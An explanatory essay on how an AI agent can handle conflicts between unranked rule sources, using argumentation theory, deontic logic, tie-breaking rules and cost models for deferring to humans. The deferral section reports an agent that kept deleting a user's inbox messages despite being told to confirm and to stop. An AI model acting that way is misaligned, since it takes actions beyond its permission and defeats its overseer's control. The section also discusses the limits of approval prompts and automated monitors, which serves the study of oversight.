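Each step follows from a coherent extension, but the agent breaches both sources half the time, and in a quarter of cases it destroys the records. It can prevent this by recording its first pick and keeping to it until the task ends. Several agents working on the same case can stay consistent by sharing one coin flip for that case. Each source then prevails in about half of the cases, but two clients with identical requests may still be treated differently.

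### Convenience, and what to tell the losing source

A free choice between coherent extensions also leaves room for bias. If disclosure takes hours of staff time and withholding takes none, the company benefits from an agent that tends to pick J2. Nobody can detect this bias from one decision, because the agent can point to a coherent extension that supports it. The bias shows up only over many cases. If an agent claims to flip a fair coin but withholds in at least nine of ten cases, the probability of that happening by chance is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

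An agent can favor one side less visibly through its choice of method. In the example with the client's contract, it could cite leximin if it wanted to disclose the records, or the sum if it wanted to withhold them. A user who writes norms after seeing those of the manufacturer and the law may also have an unfair advantage, as Liao and colleagues warn. Committing to a method before anyone knows the facts of a case leaves less room to favor one side.

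The result of a fair procedure can still be hard to justify to the source that lost. Suppose J2's regulator asks why the agent disclosed the records. Liao and colleagues explain a decision in three parts: how the conclusion follows from the norms, why the agent selected this extension, and how the extension defeats the arguments against it. The first and third parts could support either choice. The agent can say that J1's law requires disclosure and that A1 defeats A2, but if it had withheld the records, it could have told J1's regulator that J2's law forbids disclosure and that A2 defeats A1. Only the second part explains why the agent disclosed the records instead of withholding them. In the smart home example, the reason for the selection is the ranking of values, and in the smart speaker example, it is the norm that puts the law first when there is a grave danger. If the agent flipped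 a coin, it can give a reason for using the procedure but none for the result.

J2's regulator may accept that the agent gave both laws an equal chance, but it is unlikely to accept that J2's law was therefore not binding. The agent need not claim this, because its pick can determine what it does without determining which duty is valid. Horty points out that every extension may be mistaken, and that includes the one the agent picked.

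Unlike a skeptical agent that fails to disclose the records, the credulous agent has at least recorded which source it followed, so a regulator can challenge its decision.

### Publishing a tie-breaking rule

The company could publish a rule for all its agents, such as "if J1 and J2 conflict and nothing ranks them, follow the jurisdiction where the customer lives." Agents with the same facts about the customer would then agree on each case, with or without memory. Outsiders could predict the decision and check it afterwards. The company also could not change its method to suit a particular case.

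Formally, the rule fills the gap in the priority order, so only one preferred extension remains. For a customer who lives in J1, it is {A1, A3, A5}. But the company set this priority, not J1 or J2. Both laws remain in force, and J2 can still punish the company for disclosing the records. By deciding which law its agents follow, the company has also claimed an authority over the two jurisdictions that neither granted.

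How much this objection matters depends on why the ranking is missing. If J1 and J2 are incomparable, the rule contradicts no existing order, and its main benefit is that everyone acts alike. If an order exists but nobody at the company knows it, a fixed rule for the pair can be wrong every time. Suppose the company always follows J1, and J1 is as likely as J2 to be the higher-ranked source. Over 100 cases, the company makes either no mistakes or 100. If it flips a coin for each case instead, it makes about 50 mistakes whichever source ranks higher. The expected number is 50 under both methods, but a mistaken fixed rule is easier to discover and correct, since one authoritative ruling shows whether the rule is right.

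A public rule also gives the sources a reason to change their laws to win under it. If the company follows the more recent statute, J2 can prevail by passing its secrecy law again, and J1 can then pass its own law again. If the company follows the law with the heavier penalty, both legislatures have a reason to raise their penalties. A rule based on the customer's residence is harder for a legislature to exploit, though a customer who wants secrecy might move to J2 or claim to live there.

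Different companies can publish different rules, so agents from two companies that share the records may disagree again. J1 and J2 may also have their own tie-breaking rules. Liao and colleagues note that Jiminy has a single set of norms for choosing between stakeholders, whereas each country's law contains its own rules for cross-border cases. If J1's rules require the agent to apply J1's law and J2's rules require it to apply J2's, the conflict over disclosure becomes a conflict over which tie-breaking rule to use.

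The company can claim less authority by ranking its rule below every other source of priority. A treaty, a court ruling or an exception in either statute would then override the rule. The company's agents would still act consistently until one of these settled the conflict, and the company could tell J2's regulator what would change the outcome.

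## A duty to satisfy at least one source: positions between the two policies

Suppose the agent picks J1 and discloses the records. Philosophers disagree about whether it has done everything it ought to do. They distinguish a prima facie duty, which holds unless something outweighs it, from a duty all things considered, which is what the agent ought to do given every reason. J1's and J2's laws each give the agent a prima facie duty, and neither outweighs the other.

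On the conflict account, both are also duties all things considered. The agent ought to disclose the records and ought to withhold them, so it violates a duty either way. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1973 that a logic of obligation should allow such conflicts, which the standard logic makes impossible. Horty later reformulated van Fraassen's proposal in non-monotonic logic.

Brink (1994) argues in *Moral conflict and its structure* that an insoluble conflict leaves an agent with a single duty all things considered, which is to satisfy one source or the other. On this disjunctive account, an agent that discloses the records has not failed in any duty.

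### Some extension or every extension

Horty compares the two accounts in *Reasoning with Moral Conflicts* (2003) and again in a 2012 book. He states both in terms of extensions:

- Conflict account: the agent ought to do X if at least one extension supports X.
- Disjunctive account: the agent ought to do X if every extension supports X.

For the records example they give these results:

| Duty all things considered | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
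|---|---|---|
| Disclose | yes | no |
| Withhold | yes | no |
| Disclose and withhold | no | no |
| Disclose or withhold | yes | yes |
| Preserve | yes | yes |
| Encrypt | yes | yes |

The accounts therefore match credulous and skeptical acceptance, and the disjunctive account accepts floating conclusions such as the duty to preserve. Both accounts describe what the agent ought to do but not how to choose, so an agent facing J1 and J2 still has to pick an extension.

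In *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book of the same name, Thomason reports that Horty found cases in which Brink's own version fails to produce the desired conclusions. A duty to satisfy at least one source can be too weak when three duties conflict. Suppose J1, J2 and a client each require a notice by noon, and the agent has time to send only two. Under that duty, the agent could send one notice and stop. Each extension contains two of the notices, so the every-extension definition requires the agent to send two.

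That definition also works only if at least one extension exists. Horty uses default logic, in which some sets of rules have no extension. "Every extension supports X" is then trivially true for any X, so the agent would have a duty to do everything. Preferred semantics avoids this problem because every graph has at least one preferred extension.

### Can two conflicting duties both hold?

The best-known argument against the conflict account derives a contradiction from two principles. Agglomeration says that an agent that ought to do X and ought to do Y ought to do both. Voluntarism says that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. For the records example, the argument runs as follows:

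1. The agent ought to disclose the records.
2. The agent ought not to disclose them.
3. By agglomeration, it ought to disclose them and not disclose them.
4. By voluntarism, it can disclose them and not disclose them, which is false.

The conflict account rejects step 3 because one extension supports disclosure and another withholding, but none supports both. The account cannot drop agglomeration altogether, though. Suppose J1 requires disclosure by post or by courier, and the company forbids sending records by post. The agent should be able to combine these duties and conclude that it ought to use a courier. Horty's definition allows this because one extension contains both duties. Agglomeration therefore holds within an extension but fails across extensions, whereas on the disjunctive account it always holds.

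Brink thinks that other paradoxes rest on firmer principles than agglomeration and voluntarism. One derivation needs only the principle that whatever an agent ought to do is permitted, meaning that the agent has no duty to refrain from it. If the agent ought to disclose, it has no duty to withhold, which contradicts J2's duty. The conflict account has to reject this principle too. It then implies that neither disclosing nor withholding is permitted, a result that Governatori and Mullins rejected because it leaves no lawful course of action.

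On the disjunctive account, neither duty holds all things considered, so both acts are weakly permitted. The agent finds this permission by comparing finished extensions, so it cannot use the permission inside the graph to trigger a further rule, such as the rule in the Sea-Watch example that requires a ship to keep clear if it is permitted to refuse to assist.

According to Thomason, Horty shows convincingly that the arguments against conflicting duties fail, even for duties all things considered. Thomason regards both accounts as viable. An agent's designers can therefore reject the conflict account because it gives up plausible principles, but they cannot claim that logic rules it out.

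### What the agent owes the source that lost

One argument for the conflict account concerns what the agent may owe after it acts. If the agent discloses the records, the customer whose secrets J2 protected may expect an apology or compensation. On the conflict account, the explanation is simple, since the agent broke a duty. If the agent did everything it ought to do, it is less obvious why it would owe the customer anything.

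However, an agent can owe compensation for breaching a duty even when another duty outweighed it. A driver who misses lunch with a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital owes the friend an explanation, although hardly anyone would say that he ought to have gone to lunch. His promise created only a prima facie duty, which a more urgent one outweighed. A defender of the disjunctive account can likewise say of J2's customer that the losing duty was a real reason and that the agent should make up for having acted against it.

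A separate rule can also create the debt. If J2 requires anyone who discloses protected records to compensate the customer, and nothing opposes that rule, then every extension contains the duty to pay if the agent discloses. The agent can then either withhold the records or disclose them and pay. The agent gets the same instruction under either account in this case, and the accounts differ only on whether the payment makes up for a wrong.

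The dispute also matters for theories of what moral judgments are. Noncognitivists hold that these judgments express attitudes rather than state facts. They can point out that conflicting desires often persist together, as conflicting duties seem to, while a person who notices that two beliefs contradict each other has to give one up. Brink says his analysis undermines this argument for noncognitivism. If the agent's only duty all things considered is a disjunctive one, it has no conflicting judgments about what it ultimately ought to do.

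The disjunctive account can tell the company that its agent acted properly, but J2 can still fine the company for the disclosure.

### When "one or the other" gives an instruction

In a contrary conflict, the disjunctive duty rules out doing nothing. In the single-copy example, it requires the agent to store the copy in J1 or J2, whereas an agent on the grounded policy could leave it in a third country and break both laws. The duty leaves the choice between J1 and J2 open, but it limits the agent to breaking one law.

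A duty to satisfy at least one source gives no guidance in a contradictory conflict. "Disclose the records or do not disclose them" is a tautology, so the agent complies whatever it does, even if it never considers the question.

How much guidance the agent gets can depend on how it describes the conflict. Suppose there are ten records, J1 requires the agent to disclose all of them, and J2 forbids it to disclose any. If the agent applies the disjunctive duty to each record separately, it must either disclose that record or not, which rules nothing out, so all 1,024 combinations comply. Only two comply if it applies the duty to the whole set, because it must then disclose all ten records or none. This rules out disclosing only some of the records, which would break both laws.

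The duty to satisfy at least one source also applies to timing. If J1 requires disclosure by Friday and J2 forbids disclosure at any time, the agent ought to disclose by Friday or never, because disclosing on Saturday would break both laws. The duty therefore limits how long the agent can wait to disclose, but it does not determine which law the agent should follow.

The disjunctive duty can also exclude reasonable compromises. Disclosing five redacted records might give J1's investigators most of what they need and do J2's customers little harm, but it satisfies neither law. Compliance with the duty depends only on how many sources an agent satisfies, not on how badly it fails the others. An agent that cares about the size of each breach needs another principle.

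Thomason raises a similar problem about plans. An agent has to form specific intentions, but the elements common to all its possible plans may not form a coherent plan, and some plans are better than others. He therefore doubts that either of Horty's accounts suits an agent that selects goals and makes plans, and thinks such an agent needs a way to make a reasoned choice between alternatives.

### Skeptical about facts, credulous about action

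An agent can use different standards for different kinds of reasoning. Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* proposes skepticism for epistemic reasoning, about what to believe, and credulity for practical reasoning, about what to do.

His example is a university lecturer, John, who wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk the same day in a remote town called Faraway. He knows of two ways to get there, by car and by bus, and can't work on either journey. He has no reason to prefer one goal to the other, so he can rationally choose either. His friend Bob then says that Faraway can be reached by train, which would let John work on the way and achieve both goals. Another friend, Mary, warns of a railway strike on Friday. Bob doesn't believe there will be one, and John has no reason to trust either friend more.

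Prakken thinks John should not act on the belief that a train will run just because one coherent view of the evidence supports it. If John used preferred semantics for everything, he could pick an extension in which Bob is right and go to the station. Using grounded semantics for everything would leave him with no reason to choose the paper or the talk. Prakken's method rules out the train and lets John choose between the paper and the talk.

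The records example raises the same two questions if the agent doubts that J1's order is genuine. It has these arguments about the order:

- F1: The order carries the seal of J1's court, so it is authentic.
- F2: The order's case number is missing from the court's register, so it is not authentic.

A1 now relies on F1, because J1 requires disclosure only if the order is authentic. Leaving out A3 and A4, the defeats are:

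F1 ⇄ F2, F2 → A1, A1 ⇄ A2, and A5 with no arrows.

The agent applies Prakken's definition in four steps:

1. It separates the arguments into epistemic ones, which contain only steps about facts (F1 and F2), and practical ones (A1, A2 and A5). A practical argument can never defeat an epistemic one, because what ought to happen is no evidence of what is true.
2. It computes the grounded extension of the whole graph, which is {A5}.
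3. It deletes every argument that an epistemic argument defeats, unless something in the grounded extension defeats that epistemic argument. F1 and F2 delete each other, and F2 also deletes A1.
4. It finds the preferred extensions of what remains. There is only one, {A2, A5}, so the agent withholds the records and encrypts them.

Suppose a clerk then explains that the register omits confidential cases, so the missing number proves nothing. Call this argument F3. It defeats F2, and nothing defeats F3. The grounded extension becomes {F1, F3, A5}, and A1 survives the third step. Two extensions remain, one with A1 and one with A2, and the agent may choose which law to follow. The table shows what each method lets the agent do about disclosure:

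| Method | Order disputed | Order confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded for everything | No established duty | No established duty |
| Preferred for everything | Choose either law | Choose either law |
| Prakken's combination | Withhold | Choose either law |

Only the combined method responds to the clerk's evidence. It also prevents the agent from disclosing records on the basis of an order that may be forged. But anyone can block a genuine order by raising a doubt that nobody has yet answered.

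### Arguing from the action to the facts

A simpler method would be to settle all factual questions first, add the results to the agent's knowledge, and then look for preferred extensions. Prakken rejects this because practical reasoning often determines which facts matter. John, for example, has no reason to investigate the trains unless he is considering the talk.

He therefore defines a game in which one player, PRO, argues for an action and the other, CON, argues against it. The players discuss a fact only when one of them challenges it. If PRO argues for disclosure, CON can reply that the case number is missing. PRO cites the seal in response, CON repeats the objection, and PRO loses because the rules do not let PRO cite the seal again.

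If PRO argues for withholding, the burden moves to CON, who replies that J1's authentic order requires disclosure. PRO points to the missing number, CON answers with the seal, and PRO points to the number again. This time CON may not repeat its argument about the seal, so PRO wins. The unresolved doubt counts against whichever action depends on the disputed fact. Prakken proves that PRO can always win the game for an argument exactly when at least one of the extensions from the four-step definition contains that argument.

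The method depends on separating facts from duties, and the boundary isn't always obvious. Trevor Bench-Capon suggested an example that seems to derive a fact from a goal. John tends to achieve his goals and has adopted the goal of finishing his paper, so he will finish it. Prakken replies that the premise is an observer's epistemic belief about which goal John has adopted. He compares this to the difference between a norm and a statement about which norms a legal system contains. By the same reasoning, an agent should be skeptical about whether J2's statute covers these records, and credulous only about whether to obey it.

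### What if every option rests on a disputed fact?

Bench-Capon also objected that an agent whose options all rest on disputed facts cannot rationally do anything. In the records example, this would happen if J2's ban applied only to residents of J2 and the evidence about the customer's residence were also deadlocked. Prakken's method would then delete both A1 and A2.

One of two possible solutions Prakken considers is to calculate expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. John could estimate the chance of a strike and decide whether the train is worth the risk. Prakken accepts this if John can put numbers on all the uncertainties and values, but often the information is only partial and qualitative. The calculation also hides how John would work out whether a train will run.

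The other option is to show a user every credulously acceptable argument and let the user decide. Prakken allows that this may be best in some contexts, but says it blurs an important difference between conflicts about facts and conflicts about action. A conflict about facts has a true answer, so John should investigate, for example by phoning the railway company. He can rationally make an arbitrary choice when the conflict is about action, because nothing there corresponds to truth.

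Baroni and Giacomin, in *Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation*, give the same reason for the different standards. Conflicts about facts come mainly from incomplete information, while conflicts about action arise because an agent cannot achieve all its goals. They add that values may settle a practical conflict before an arbitrary choice is needed. For example, if John has to give the talk, a train on which he can work is better than a car.

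Prakken's replies work well when an agent has time to investigate. They don't cover what it should do if nobody answers the phone and the train leaves in five minutes. Expected utility then seems hard to avoid, even with rough numbers. His claim about arbitrary choice also assumes that the options have no ranking. If J1 and J2 have a ranking that the agent doesn't know, the agent should look for it before choosing.

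Prakken suggests that his combination suits legal reasoning, because parties have to prove the facts of a case, but the proven facts may lead to alternative legal consequences. He does not claim that it is always best.

### When definitions of "permitted" agree

Two preferred extensions have so far meant that an agent may choose, but they can also mean that neither choice is permitted. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by formalizing an ethical theory of the philosopher Chris Tucker, which gives every reason two weights. Justifying weight pushes an option toward being permissible, and requiring weight pushes the alternatives toward being impermissible. For example, avoiding severe burns can justify staying out of a burning building without requiring anyone to stay out.

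Write JW(x, y) and RW(x, y) for the total justifying and requiring weight in favor of option x when the agent compares it with y. In the graph, the options themselves are the arguments, and:

x attacks y if and only if RW(x, y) > JW(y, x).

An option is permitted if no other option attacks it. The table applies this definition to disclosing (D) and withholding (W) the records, using invented weights that are the same for J1's duty and J2's:

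| Weight of each duty | Attacks | Permitted | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying 8, requiring 8 | none | D and W | {D, W} |
| Justifying 5, requiring 8 | D ⇄ W | neither | {D} and {W} |

If the duties' justifying and requiring weights are equal, the agent may obey either J1 or J2, as on the disjunctive account. If their requiring weights are greater than their justifying weights, each duty makes the other option impermissible, as on the conflict account. Which account is right may therefore depend on whether obeying J1 is enough to justify disobeying J2.

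The extension {D, W} lists the permitted options without requiring the agent to do both, so Yu and colleagues define a second graph for choosing among them. Any two options that do not attack each other in the first graph attack each other in the second, and any two that do attack each other in the first each attack themselves in the second. This gives the extensions {D} and {W} in the first row of the table and only the empty set in the second row. They prove that an option is permitted exactly when it belongs to some preferred extension of the second graph.

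In the original graph, the permitted options match the grounded extension only under certain conditions. Suppose A attacks B and B attacks C, but A does not attack C. The grounded extension is {A, C}, because A defends C, but C is not permitted, because B attacks it. Yu and colleagues rule this out with two assumptions. The first is that an option has the same reasons, with the same weights, in every comparison. The second is that all reasons are of one type: all justify more than they require, all justify as much as they require, or all require more than they justify. The permitted options then form the grounded extension. For the first two types, this is also the only preferred and stable extension. For the third, there may be several preferred extensions, each containing exactly one option.

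When several options are permitted, Yu and colleagues compare the margins by which they pass the test. In their example, a judge is deciding custody of a child who has a closer bond with the father (justifying 7, requiring 3), but the mother lives in a better school district (justifying 6, requiring 2). The judge may choose either parent, since 7 is at least 2 and 6 is at least 3. The father's margin is 5 (7 − 2) and the mother's is 3 (6 − 3), so the judge should choose the father.

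Someone has to assign the weights for this comparison. If J1's and J2's duties have equal weights, as in the table, the margins tie and the agent still has to choose. Unequal weights would amount to ranking J1 and J2.

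## Deferring to a human: when to ask, whom, and what to do meanwhile

A deferring agent can use its graph of arguments to decide when to ask a human and what to ask about. The procedure has five steps:

1. Detect that the extensions differ on the next action.
2. Find the unranked pair of sources responsible for the difference.
3. Show the human both extensions and the consequences of following each.
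4. Receive an answer.
5. Record the answer as a priority, either for this case only or for later cases too.

### From a split graph to a question

In the records example, an agent that accepts shared conclusions can encrypt and preserve the records without asking anyone. It needs an answer only before it discloses the records or lets a deadline for disclosing them pass.

A language model that has not built a graph needs another way to detect the conflict. It could use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. A 50/50 split has higher entropy than a 10/90 split. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that entropy cannot identify incomparable options, which the paper calls incommensurable. Entropy is also high when the options are equal or when the model lacks information.

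Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models that put slightly different weights on its objectives. If the models disagree about the best option, the choice is hard. The disagreement would survive a small improvement to one option, so it would pass the earlier test for incomparability. Wang does not test the idea, and the meaning of a disagreement would depend on why the weights differ. It points to incommensurable options if each weighting is permissible, but to missing information if the designers varied the weights because they did not know the right ones.

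The second step reverses the usual calculation from priorities to extensions. In *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2020) start from an extension and compute every set of preferences that would produce it. They also identify which preferences are unique to one extension. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) applies the idea to graphs whose arguments have no internal structure. In the records case, J1 and J2 are the only unranked pair, so the agent should ask about that pair.

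When several pairs are unranked, it is less obvious which pair the agent should ask about. In the earlier example with a client's contract, J1 ranks above the contract, but J2 is unranked against both. If the agent asks how J1 and J2 rank, either answer leaves one preferred extension. Asking about J2 and the contract helps only if the contract ranks above J2, because J1 then ranks above J2 too, provided that rankings are transitive. If J2 ranks above the contract, both extensions remain and the agent has to ask again.

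How the agent words the question also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, for instance by showing a command but not its effect on their files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. If the agent asks only whether to send a file to J1's court, it leaves out J2's ban, which the human needs to know about to decide.

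Showing the human both extensions is more like presenting a plan than asking to approve a single action, and people seem to examine plans more critically. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Part of the gap may arise because most permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval.

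The human should also be able to give an answer that the agent did not list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human validation in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. With user confirmation, the operator answers yes or no, while return of control lets the operator change the details or add context before the agent acts. Return of control suits the records better, since a manager may know that J1's court would accept a narrower set of files.

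### Missing information and missing authority

If J1 and J2 have an order that the agent doesn't know, the human supplies information. A lawyer might find a treaty under which J1 prevails. That answer is right or wrong regardless of whether a lawyer or a junior clerk gives it.

If the jurisdictions are incomparable, the human supplies a decision. A manager who tells the agent to disclose the records has not discovered that J1 prevails. She has decided which law the company will breach and taken responsibility for the breach. She has authority over what the company does but none over J1 or J2. The agent should therefore ask different people for different things:

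| What is missing | Whom to ask | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as where the customer lives | Whoever knows it | May remove the conflict |
| The meaning of a client's instruction | The client | May remove the conflict |
| Knowledge of an existing ranking | A lawyer | Identifies the extension that holds |
| A decision between incomparable sources | A manager who can answer for the company | Commits the company to one extension |
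| A ranking with legal force | A court or the two governments | May create an order |

The person at the keyboard may be none of these. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends assigning oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate what the agent produces. An agent that doesn't know whether an order of priority exists can ask the lawyer first. If the lawyer says nobody has ranked the sources, the agent knows to go to the manager next.

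Philosophers disagree about whether the manager is needed. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants machines to recognize hard choices and bring in a human. By hard choices she means those between options "on a par", which can be compared although neither is better and they are not equally good. She says that nothing about such options makes it permissible to flip a coin between them, whereas something about options that cannot be compared always does. Demands from two unranked sources could be of either kind, so on her view the agent would first have to know whether those of J1 and J2 can be compared. Even if they cannot, the company may want a human to decide, for example so that someone can explain the breach to a regulator.

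Wang puts more weight on the stakes. Someone who cannot choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday may pick arbitrarily. An arbitrary pick seems wrong for Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Disclosing a customer's medical records to a foreign court is more like the student's choice, while disclosing a delivery address may be more like choosing a holiday.

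### When asking is worth the cost

When an order exists but is unknown, the agent can compare the expected loss from asking with the expected loss from acting on its best guess. Let:

- p be the probability of the likelier order,
- L be the loss from acting on the wrong order,
- q be the probability that the human's answer is right,
- c be the cost of asking and waiting.

An agent that doesn't ask follows the likelier order and is wrong with probability 1 − p. An agent that asks pays c and is wrong with probability 1 − q. It should therefore ask if:

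c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L

This is the same as c < (q − p)L. The answer has to be more reliable than the agent's own guess, by enough to cover the cost. With p = 0.6, L = 100 and c = 15, the result depends on q as follows:

| q | Expected loss if it asks | Expected loss if it doesn't | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 40 | Ask |
| 0.75 | 15 + 25 = 40 | 40 | Either |
| 0.7 | 15 + 30 = 45 | 40 | Don't ask |

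With the same L and c, an agent that is at least 85% sure of the order of priority should not ask even a perfectly reliable human.

The rule assumes that both mistakes cause the same loss. Suppose instead that wrongly disclosing the records causes a loss of 100, because nobody can take them back, and wrongly withholding them causes a loss of 30. J1 still has a 0.6 probability of prevailing. Without asking, the agent's expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40 if it discloses and 0.6 × 30 = 18 if it withholds, so it should withhold even though J1 will probably prevail. Asking someone with q = 0.9 has an expected loss of 15 + 0.1 × (40 + 18) = 20.8, which is more than 18, so the agent should no longer ask.

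It can also matter whether the agent asks for a verdict or for a fact. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which such a system is right half the time, however it divides the cases. A system that combined its own signal with a feature supplied by the expert would do better. The same problem could arise with the records. Suppose a treaty gives J1 priority if the customer and the server are in the same jurisdiction, and otherwise gives J2 priority. The agent knows where the server is, and an employee knows where the customer lives. An employee who is asked which jurisdiction prevails can only guess, but the agent can work it out if it asks where the customer lives.

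None of this works if J1 and J2 are incomparable. There is then no correct order to estimate, get wrong or ask about, so p, L and q have no meaning. An agent that entered p = 0.5 to represent the missing ranking would calculate an expected loss of 50 from choosing the wrong order, a mistake it cannot make. It can still estimate each jurisdiction's fines, but the smaller fine doesn't show which law prevails.

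If the agent is unsure whether an order exists, it can multiply the benefit by e, the probability that one does, and ask for information only if c < e(q − p)L. With q = 0.9 and the other numbers as before, e must exceed one half. If e is lower, the agent has no reason to consult the lawyer, though it may still need the manager to decide.

### How often agents ask and people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops work. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Requests for approval made up 11%, and none of the five most common reasons was a conflict between rule sources. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic used its own model to classify the data, almost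 all of which concerned software, and it warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Other products interrupt users less. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption when an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures whether agents ask the right questions. Each programming or database task contains three to five obstacles that the agent can remove only by asking a specific question. The score falls if the agent misses an obstacle or asks needlessly. Agents trained on this score by reinforcement learning found more of the obstacles, asked fewer useless questions and completed more tasks. Agents can apparently learn to recognize when information is missing. The benchmark does not cover missing authority, because every obstacle has an answer that someone knows.

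People's answers are a bigger problem for the asking rule than the agents' questions. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly (automation bias), and they become less attentive when they have to answer many requests (approval fatigue). Both problems are older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research from 2010 and 2012 showing that people accept consent dialogs that look familiar, and that few read or understand the permissions an app requests at installation.

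Either tendency lowers q. Suppose the agent recommends following the likelier order, and a share s of reviewers approve without thinking. Their answers are right only as often as the agent's own guess. If the remaining reviewers are right 90% of the time, then:

q = s × 0.6 + (1 − s) × 0.9

In the earlier example, asking was worthwhile only if q was above 0.75, so s must be below one half. If everyone approved without thinking, the agent would lose 15 by asking and get back only its own opinion. It could guard against this by presenting the two extensions without recommending one.

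Approval data suggest that s can be high. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. To test how carefully people read them, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what it called a coding study. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

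The company used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the automated check. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the automated check still misses 11% of the commands. Such a check also cannot replace a human when sources are incomparable, because no classifier can detect which of two unranked laws prevails. The danger of a command that deletes a production database, by contrast, does not depend on who reviews it.

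*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares a guard that asks a reviewer five questions with one that asks hundreds. The second nominally provides more oversight, but the tired reviewer may approve a malicious action that a fresh one would have caught. These results come from a model of fatigue, not a study of people. If they hold, the asking rule is incomplete, because it ignores that each question lowers q for later questions. An agent with ten disputes between J1 and J2 should then ask once which jurisdiction takes priority, if it has reason to think the same ranking applies to all ten.

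Recent work on learning to defer covers some of these constraints. Earlier systems decided whether to pass a case to a single expert, and later ones also had to choose among several. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited availability, and its system learns how accurate they are from feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. An agent could estimate q for each lawyer this way. The method needs correct answers to learn from, so it cannot show which manager chooses better between incomparable sources.

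### Waiting for an answer

An agent that defers to a human still follows a skeptical or credulous policy while it waits for an answer. For example, if it asks on Monday, gets an answer on Thursday and leaves the records where they are in the meantime, it follows J2 for three days. If its developers did not choose a policy for the wait, the agent follows its software's default.

Some steps are compatible with both answers. The agent can encrypt and preserve the records, pause any job that would erase them, and assemble the files so that disclosure would take minutes. It can also ask J1's court for more time. Disclosing half the records to show good faith is compatible with neither answer, because it breaks both laws.

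If an action is easy to undo, the agent can choose an extension provisionally and switch when the answer arrives. This could cover most of what agents do at present, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. Its example is sending an e-mail to a customer. Disclosing the records is also irreversible. The estimate counts each action separately, however, and a series of harmless steps can add up to something irreversible.

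With a deadline, the agent has to decide before one of the options disappears. Suppose J1 needs the records by Friday, J1 is the likelier winner at 0.6, and the human's answer is right 90% of the time. Let a be the probability that the answer arrives by Friday. With L = 100 for either mistake and c = 15, the value of asking depends on what the agent does if it hears nothing:

| Default at the deadline | Expected loss if it asks | Ask if |
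|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 15 + 10a + 40(1 − a) | a > 0.5 |
| Withhold | 15 + 10a + 60(1 − a) | a > 0.7 |

An agent that withholds information by default needs a faster reply from the human, because it follows the less likely order of priority until the reply comes. If wrongful disclosure were much worse than wrongful withholding, the opposite could be true.

Some decisions leave no time to ask. Wang notes that a self-driving car could face many hard choices on a single trip, and that handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and create serious hazards. Human designers then have to set the default before anyone knows the details of the case.

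The default also needs enforcement outside the language model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An agent that needs someone else's key to send the records is safer than one told only to wait.

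### What to record

When the manager says "disclose", the agent can record any one of three priorities: A1 prevails over A2 for these records, J1's disclosure rules prevail over J2's secrecy rules, or J1 ranks above J2 on everything. The manager may have meant only the first.

Broad records of a person's decisions reduce how often an agent has to ask, but they can go beyond what the person decided. Mahesar and colleagues describe a travel site that infers from one booking that a customer prefers trains to planes and applies this to her next trip. Another system, Janus, turned single permissions into general rules, and Yan reports that tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Users of coding agents also write broad rules themselves. According to Anthropic, 43% of active command-line users have created rules that allow any code run through a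 particular interpreter, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing everything.

Narrow records have the opposite fault, as Yan found in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved each action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer forwarded to them. The third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

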